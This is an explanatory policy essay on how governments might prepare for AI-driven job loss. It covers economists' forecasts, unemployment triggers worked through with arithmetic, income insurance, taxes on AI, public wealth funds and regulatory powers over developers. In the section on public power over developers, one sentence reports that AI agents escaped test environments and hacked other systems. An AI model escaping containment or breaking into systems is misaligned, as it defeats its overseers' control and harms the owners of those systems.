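Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 leading economists for longer-term forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots could do almost any household or factory task. The economists gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario in which AI could, for example, complete five-day programming jobs.

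| Median forecast for the United States in 2050 | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Size of the economy | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Share of adults working or looking for work (62.6% in 2025) | 58% | 55% |

In the rapid scenario, the economists attributed about half of the fall in participation, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected the richest 10% of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

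Even 3.5% growth would fall well short of the roughly 6 to 10% a year that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set as the threshold for transformative AI. Most of the economists therefore doubted that AI would transform the economy that quickly, even if it could outperform people at many tasks. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for such growth in a rich country. They were also very unsure, with 80% ranges for the rapid scenario of 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation.

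AI may not follow the precedents they relied on, and the survey closed before the advances in mathematics that changed Patel's mind. But economists who study past technologies have good reason to expect delays, and AI's small effect on total employment so far is consistent with their view.

Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining for people leaving jobs at high risk of automation, more than supported any other policy. They estimated that retraining would raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, in the rapid scenario. Participation in that scenario would already have fallen by 3.5 points. The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance suggests that training can help for some years if it reaches people and leads to lasting work. When new work does not last, insurance against lost income becomes more important.

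## How proposed preparations for transformative AI would work

Most American plans for dealing with AI center on insurance against lost income, but few had become law by December 2026. Several states had limited replacing people with AI, and the European Union had gained powers over the companies that develop it. Most other measures were still proposals.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) covers most types of measures under discussion. It sorts policies for the United States by how many people are out of work.

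| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with people changing jobs often | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, and tax credits for firms that keep and retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people with no benefits left, and possibly limits on how fast firms displace workers |
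| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes, with a basic income or public wealth fund among the options |

Anthropic based its recommendations on the AI it expected to exist by about mid-2027. The third scenario, which is closest to transformative AI, is therefore the least developed, and the company says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for it.

*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, sorts proposals by purpose instead. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" reduce the harm to people who lose out, and "shifts" change the role of work or the ownership of wealth. The two frameworks differ most on timing. Brookings wants brakes early, to give people time to adapt, whereas Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement only once disruption had reached roughly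 the 10% level.

| Function | Already law | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting disruption | Regular government surveys of workers and firms | Faster surveys, compulsory reports of AI-related layoffs, a federal unit to track AI |
| Replacing income | State unemployment insurance, with federal extensions | A better national trigger, wider eligibility, wage insurance |
| Slowing or redirecting deployment | State laws that reserve some jobs and decisions for people | Tax credits, taxes on AI use, limits on the pace of displacement |
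| Sharing ownership and revenue | Federal investment accounts for children | Accounts for adults, public wealth funds, new taxes |
| Power over developers | The EU's AI Act | American power to block dangerous models, Britain's Manchester Compact |

### Detecting disruption

Governments have to collect data continuously because they cannot go back and measure what they missed. Anthropic wants more money for statistical agencies, and rules requiring AI companies and other firms to report how they use AI and how it affects their workers. It also proposes a small government unit that would track AI through each industry and warn when a policy response was due. Taxpayers would fund the agencies and the unit, and firms would pay for their own reporting.

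Existing statistics can miss changes within a job, such as when an accountant keeps the same title while AI takes over most of the work. ARI (2025), an American AI policy advocacy group, wants to improve the official list of occupations and O*NET, a government database of what each occupation involves. It also wants new surveys that follow the same workers for years, as German social security records do. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, similarly recommends frequent data on AI adoption and closer tracking of how people move between jobs.

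The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bipartisan US bill, would require employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI. Employers would have to judge the cause themselves, and some have a reason to misstate it. A company that overhired during the pandemic, for example, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. A company that stops hiring graduates would have no layoffs to disclose, even though AI's effects have so far been easiest to see in slower hiring.

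AI companies can see some changes before any government survey records them. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people give its Claude models, but acknowledges that one company's data is incomplete. Usage data also cannot show whether anyone lost a job because a task moved to Claude. According to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, Google has endorsed eight bipartisan proposals, including a bill to collect better data on AI and the labour market.

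### A trigger at 10% unemployment

An automatic trigger starts a policy when an indicator crosses a set level, without a new vote. Anthropic prefers the unemployment rate as the main signal because it is familiar and the government measures it regularly. But the official rate generally counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks.

Suppose a law starts extra aid at 10% unemployment. Of 100 people in the labour force, 4 are unemployed, and 6 more then lose their jobs. Another 60 adults are retired, studying or otherwise outside the labour force.

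| | Before | All 10 look for work | 3 stop looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 96 | 90 | 90 |
| People who count as unemployed | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Labour force | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 10% | 7.2% |
| Share of all adults with jobs | 60% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Does aid start? | No | Yes | No |

Both cases involve the same number of lost jobs, but aid starts in only one. People are also more likely to stop looking for work when AI has devalued their whole occupation, because they can see that there are few jobs to look for.

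The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a broader unemployment rate that includes people who want a job and have looked within the past year. If the three who stopped looking still wanted work, that rate would be 10% in both cases. But once they had gone a year without looking, this rate would exclude them too.

The share of adults with jobs does not depend on how many people are looking for work, but it falls as a population ages, so economists often use the share among people aged 25 to 54. That age range leaves out most people who recently graduated, the group that AI seems to have hurt first. A policy trigger for AI would need a separate measure for them.

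Another option is to respond to a rapid rise in unemployment instead of a high level. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. A rise from 4% to 7.2% would easily meet that test. But the test can give false alarms, as in July 2024, when unemployment met it but no recession followed.

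If the six people had all found worse-paid work, none of the measures in the table would have changed. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income as well. Statisticians publish figures for labour's share only quarterly and later revise them, so the figures are better for confirming a lasting change than for deciding when to start emergency aid.

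Delays matter even with a good indicator. Suppose unemployment rises from 4% by one percentage point a month, and the trigger is a three-month average of 10%, so that a single odd result doesn't set it off. Unemployment reaches 10% in the sixth month. The average reaches 10% in the seventh, and the government publishes it early in the eighth. By then, someone in Florida who lost a job in the first month would have had 12 weeks of benefits, then about four months with none. The figure may also be missing altogether, as in October 2025, when a federal shutdown stopped the household survey and the government never published an unemployment rate for that month.

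The boundary of Anthropic's third scenario is also unclear, since American unemployment was about 25% in 1933 but 14.8% at its peak in 2020. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* models the American economy in the coming years. In its most extreme scenario for 2030, the economy grows by 15.4% a year and employment in cognitive occupations has fallen by 21.5%, but overall unemployment is only 11.9%, lower than in either of those years. Unemployment alone would therefore not show that the third scenario had begun, even in an economy with no historical precedent. Unemployment could be higher than the model implies because, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, the model ignores whether people who lose their income can still buy what the economy produces.

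### Replacing lost income

The United States has had an automatic trigger for extending unemployment benefits since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme adds 13 to 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment, and the federal government normally pays half the cost. But *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the think tank Equitable Growth, says flawed triggers have given the programme a very limited role in recessions. Congress has had to pass temporary expansions nine times.

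The basic trigger requires the share of insured workers claiming benefits to reach 5% and to be at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost 75% of unemployed people who might have qualified for benefits did not apply. If only 3 of the 10 unemployed people in the earlier example claimed benefits, the rate would be about 3.3% and the extension would not start. In a long slump, the 20% condition can also end the extra weeks while unemployment is still high, because the rate has stopped rising. States can add a trigger based on ordinary unemployment, but many have not.

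Anthropic wants benefit extensions to start automatically under the same rule in every state. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, goes further by proposing a national system with a guaranteed minimum benefit, wider eligibility and triggers tied to layoffs. Layoff data can arrive within days, so these triggers would work faster than ones based on the unemployment rate, but they would miss a slowdown in hiring.

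People generally need about a year of earnings to qualify for unemployment insurance, which excludes many graduates looking for a first job. Freelancers usually don't qualify either. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for people who cannot find a first job after a documented search, and for those whose benefits have run out. But it proposes these payments only for its 10% unemployment scenario. At 5% unemployment, a graduate with no job would get help with training and job matching but no income.

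Payroll taxes on employers fund most unemployment benefits. Firms that lay off more people pay a higher rate, but AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that states often cap the increase. A firm that replaced most of its staff with AI might pay much less in tax than its former workers received in benefits, and its taxable payroll would be smaller afterwards.

Wage insurance replaces part of the income people lose when they take a worse-paid job. If someone who earned $80,000 finds work at $60,000, the government might pay half the difference, or $10,000 a year. If the offer persuades that person to start three months sooner, the government saves about $6,500 in benefits at $500 a week. It also collects $3,750 in tax on the extra pay if the tax rate is 25%. The total of $10,250 covers one year of wage insurance but only about half the cost of two. Anthropic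 cites American evidence that such schemes can pay for themselves, and less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Such schemes also depend on workers being able to find another job.

Some proposals would insure people specifically against disruption from AI. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes one such scheme and estimates its cost. Any scheme that pays only for job losses caused by AI must determine the cause of each loss, and a similar test kept early applicants from getting Trade Adjustment Assistance. The cause would be hardest to determine in a recession, when firms also cut jobs for many other reasons. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Leibenluft advises governments to avoid complex approvals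 and pay quickly.

Scale is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for "Automation Adjustment Assistance", which could start at about $700 million a year. The American labour force is roughly 170 million people, so if unemployment rose from 4% to 10%, about 10 million more people would be out of work, and the initial budget would provide about $70 a year for each of them. Mittal and Manning would let the programme grow as more workers were displaced, possibly by taxing the AI revenue of very large companies, but its value would depend almost entirely on how fast it grew.

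*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions deliver unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions already run unemployment funds in Sweden and Denmark, which gives workers a reason to join. The approach could help people claim the benefits they are owed, and it could build an organisation that would defend the programme. Unions in the United States would start with few members. Brookings reports that under 6% of private-sector workers there belong to a union and that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised.

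### Slowing or redirecting deployment

Some American states already restrict the use of AI in place of human workers or human judgement. In 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. In 2024 California passed a law requiring human judgement in certain decisions made with the help of algorithms, such as whether a health insurer will cover a treatment, and a politically varied group of states has enacted similar laws. These rules apply without an economic trigger. State agencies and licensing boards can enforce them, while employers and customers pay for the extra labour.

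Laws that require a human decision may have little effect on employment. If an insurer needs a doctor's judgement to refuse a claim, AI can prepare a hundred cases for one doctor to approve. The law doesn't protect the jobs of the people who used to prepare the files, and a hurried doctor may approve whatever the software recommends.

Anthropic's proposal for the 10% scenario is much broader. The company would support regulations and incentives to control how fast firms displace workers, provided they applied to every firm, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". The framework doesn't explain how regulators would measure displacement. A limit on layoffs would bind a bank with 50,000 employees but not a new company that used AI from the start and had no one to lay off. The bank could then lose its customers to the new company, and its workers would lose their jobs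 anyway. Foreign firms selling services online would raise the same problem.

Tax credits for keeping workers would cost the government money instead of restricting firms. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees plans to dismiss 100 of them, and the government offers $5,000 for each worker the company keeps. If the company keeps everyone, the credit costs $5 million, or $50,000 for each job saved, because 900 of the payments are for workers who were never at risk. Anthropic would limit its credits to workers who move into substantially different roles, which would reduce this waste but encourage firms to exaggerate how much a job had changed. It also warns that such credits can keep unproductive firms alive.

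Other proposals would tax AI use. A token tax would charge for the small units of text that AI models process. Participants in a discussion hosted by EPI (2026), a think tank close to the American labour movement, suggested it as a way to slow the use of AI. Anthropic's 2025 list presents it mainly as a source of revenue. The two aims conflict, since a tax that deters most use collects little money. A token tax would also apply equally to a tool that helps a nurse and one that replaces a clerk, so it is a poor way to encourage AI that complements workers.

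New York legislators have introduced bills that would either tax companies for replacing workers or deny those companies subsidies. Denying a subsidy is easier to enforce than a tax because the company has to apply for it, and officials can require information about jobs in advance. However, it has no effect on companies that do not want subsidies.

### Sharing ownership and revenue

Shared ownership has to start early because investments take time to grow. In 2025, Congress created tax-advantaged investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic proposes extending the accounts in stages to all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and letting people spend the money on retraining or moving.

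At a real return of 5% a year, a $1,000 deposit grows to about $1,280 in five years and $2,410 in eighteen. Neither amount would support a family for long. For an account to reach $20,000 in five years, the deposit would have to be about $15,700, and making that deposit for all 170 million people in the labour force would cost about $2.7 trillion. Anthropic accepts that the accounts cannot compensate for job losses that happen soon.

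The accounts can currently hold only index funds, which spread money across many companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting them hold stakes in AI companies. These shares might rise in value as AI replaced workers, acting as a kind of insurance. But they could also fall sharply if investors had overestimated AI's profits, and workers in the industry could then lose their savings and jobs at the same time.

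A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies collectively and could pay a dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does. Brookings reports that an OpenAI white paper described such a fund but did not endorse specific proposals. Governments could buy the shares, tax companies to pay for them, or require companies to hand them over. That choice largely determines who pays, so a company that supports a wealth fund only in general terms commits itself to very little.

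A government needs to consider its revenue whichever scheme it chooses. The United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, so a shift of income from workers to owners reduces tax revenue. Suppose the government takes 25.5% of labour income and 10% of capital income, close to the rates that Acemoglu and colleagues estimated for the 2010s. If workers receive 60% of national income, the government collects 19.3% of national income. If their share falls to 40%, it collects 16.2%, and the economy would have to grow by about 19% for it to collect the same amount as before.

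The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have studied which taxes could make up the lost revenue. While people still account for most consumption, a government could tax the AI services they buy. If AI systems themselves used much of the economy's output, it might have to tax computing power and other hardware, even though this would discourage investment. Anthropic's list also includes a value-added tax, which every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already has except the United States.

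Countries without leading AI companies face more difficulty in sharing the gains from AI with their citizens. They can tax sales to those citizens, but most of the profits and shares may be abroad. One British proposal, the AI Bond, would invest in AI and spread the returns across the country. Its success would depend on whether Britain could buy valuable assets at a reasonable price.

### Public power over AI developers

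The EU has gone furthest in giving a public body legal power over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can act on its own concerns or on a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Its staff are publicly funded, while companies cover their own compliance costs.

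These powers concern safety and people's rights far more than jobs, and they may soon face their first real test. Reuters reported in early December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover what happens before a company puts a model on the market. If they are right, the Commission has the least power at the stage when a dangerous ability may first appear.

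In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

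The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include the two countries whose competition matters most. But G20 statements are made by consensus and are not legally binding. Unless governments also agreed on inspectors, a budget and penalties, the compact would depend on each country enforcing it at home, and Britain would have no AI law of its own to enforce.

Anthropic has proposed giving the US federal government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. It describes this plan, the Advanced AI Framework, as a response to catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for a well-funded board of technical experts, according to AI Tech Brief's *AI's economic reckoning*. Testing would be voluntary at first, but later a model would have to pass before its release in the American market. Such a board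 would need people who understand the newest models, most of whom work for the companies it would judge.

### What developers gain from their own proposals

AI companies have an interest in the rules they recommend. A uniform limit on the pace of deployment would protect a cautious company from faster rivals, and government aid for displaced workers could reduce opposition to the products that displaced them. If millions of people held shares in AI companies, politicians might hesitate to pass laws that lowered the value of those shares.

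Anthropic's offers vary in how much they would cost the company. It has pledged $350 million for policy research and a fellowship programme, about half the initial annual budget of Mittal and Manning's scheme. It acknowledges that taxes on computing power or tokens would reduce its revenue, and says it is willing to pay its "fair share". It has not endorsed a specific tax rate, though doing so would be better evidence of willingness to pay than a general promise.

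A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Some British mill owners wanted factory laws partly to restrain their competitors, and the inspectors still helped children. But legislators should look carefully at what a self-interested developer leaves out. Anthropic's framework sets out detailed programmes for workers but only lists taxes that might one day pay for them.

### The case for waiting

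Total employment has hardly changed so far, and nobody knows which workers AI will affect most. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* therefore warns against elaborate new schemes. If a government had retrained a million people as programmers in 2022, it might now have to retrain them again. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* also expects uneven effects, and prefers targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping intervention.

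Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, oppose any expansion of the safety net, arguing that such programmes have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. Temporary help has a better record. Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work, and trade assistance raised the earnings of those it reached for several years. But these studies cannot show how people would respond to a permanent income, so Solon and Gramm's objection is stronger against a basic income than against a few extra months of benefits.

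Regulation can also protect the largest companies. If testing a model costs €10 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of €20 billion, but 10% for one with sales of €100 million. The EU reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for the most powerful models, usually those trained with very large amounts of computing power. But a computing threshold can go out of date as researchers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.

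Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses does not justify failing to help workers now. Whether that is right depends on what a measure costs if the disruption never comes. Suppose modern benefit systems cost $5 billion and would save $40 billion in fraud, delays and misdirected payments during a severe slump. They are worth buying if the chance of such a slump before the systems need replacing is above 12.5%. The United States had severe slumps in 2008 and 2020 that were unrelated to AI, so the systems could be worth buying even if AI causes no disruption.

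Automatic triggers are even cheaper, because a government can write the rule now and pay nothing until unemployment rises. Spending $2.7 trillion on investment accounts risks much more money on a particular prediction about the future. A government could start with the people most at risk and expand the accounts as evidence arrives, but each year it waits leaves the investments less time to grow.
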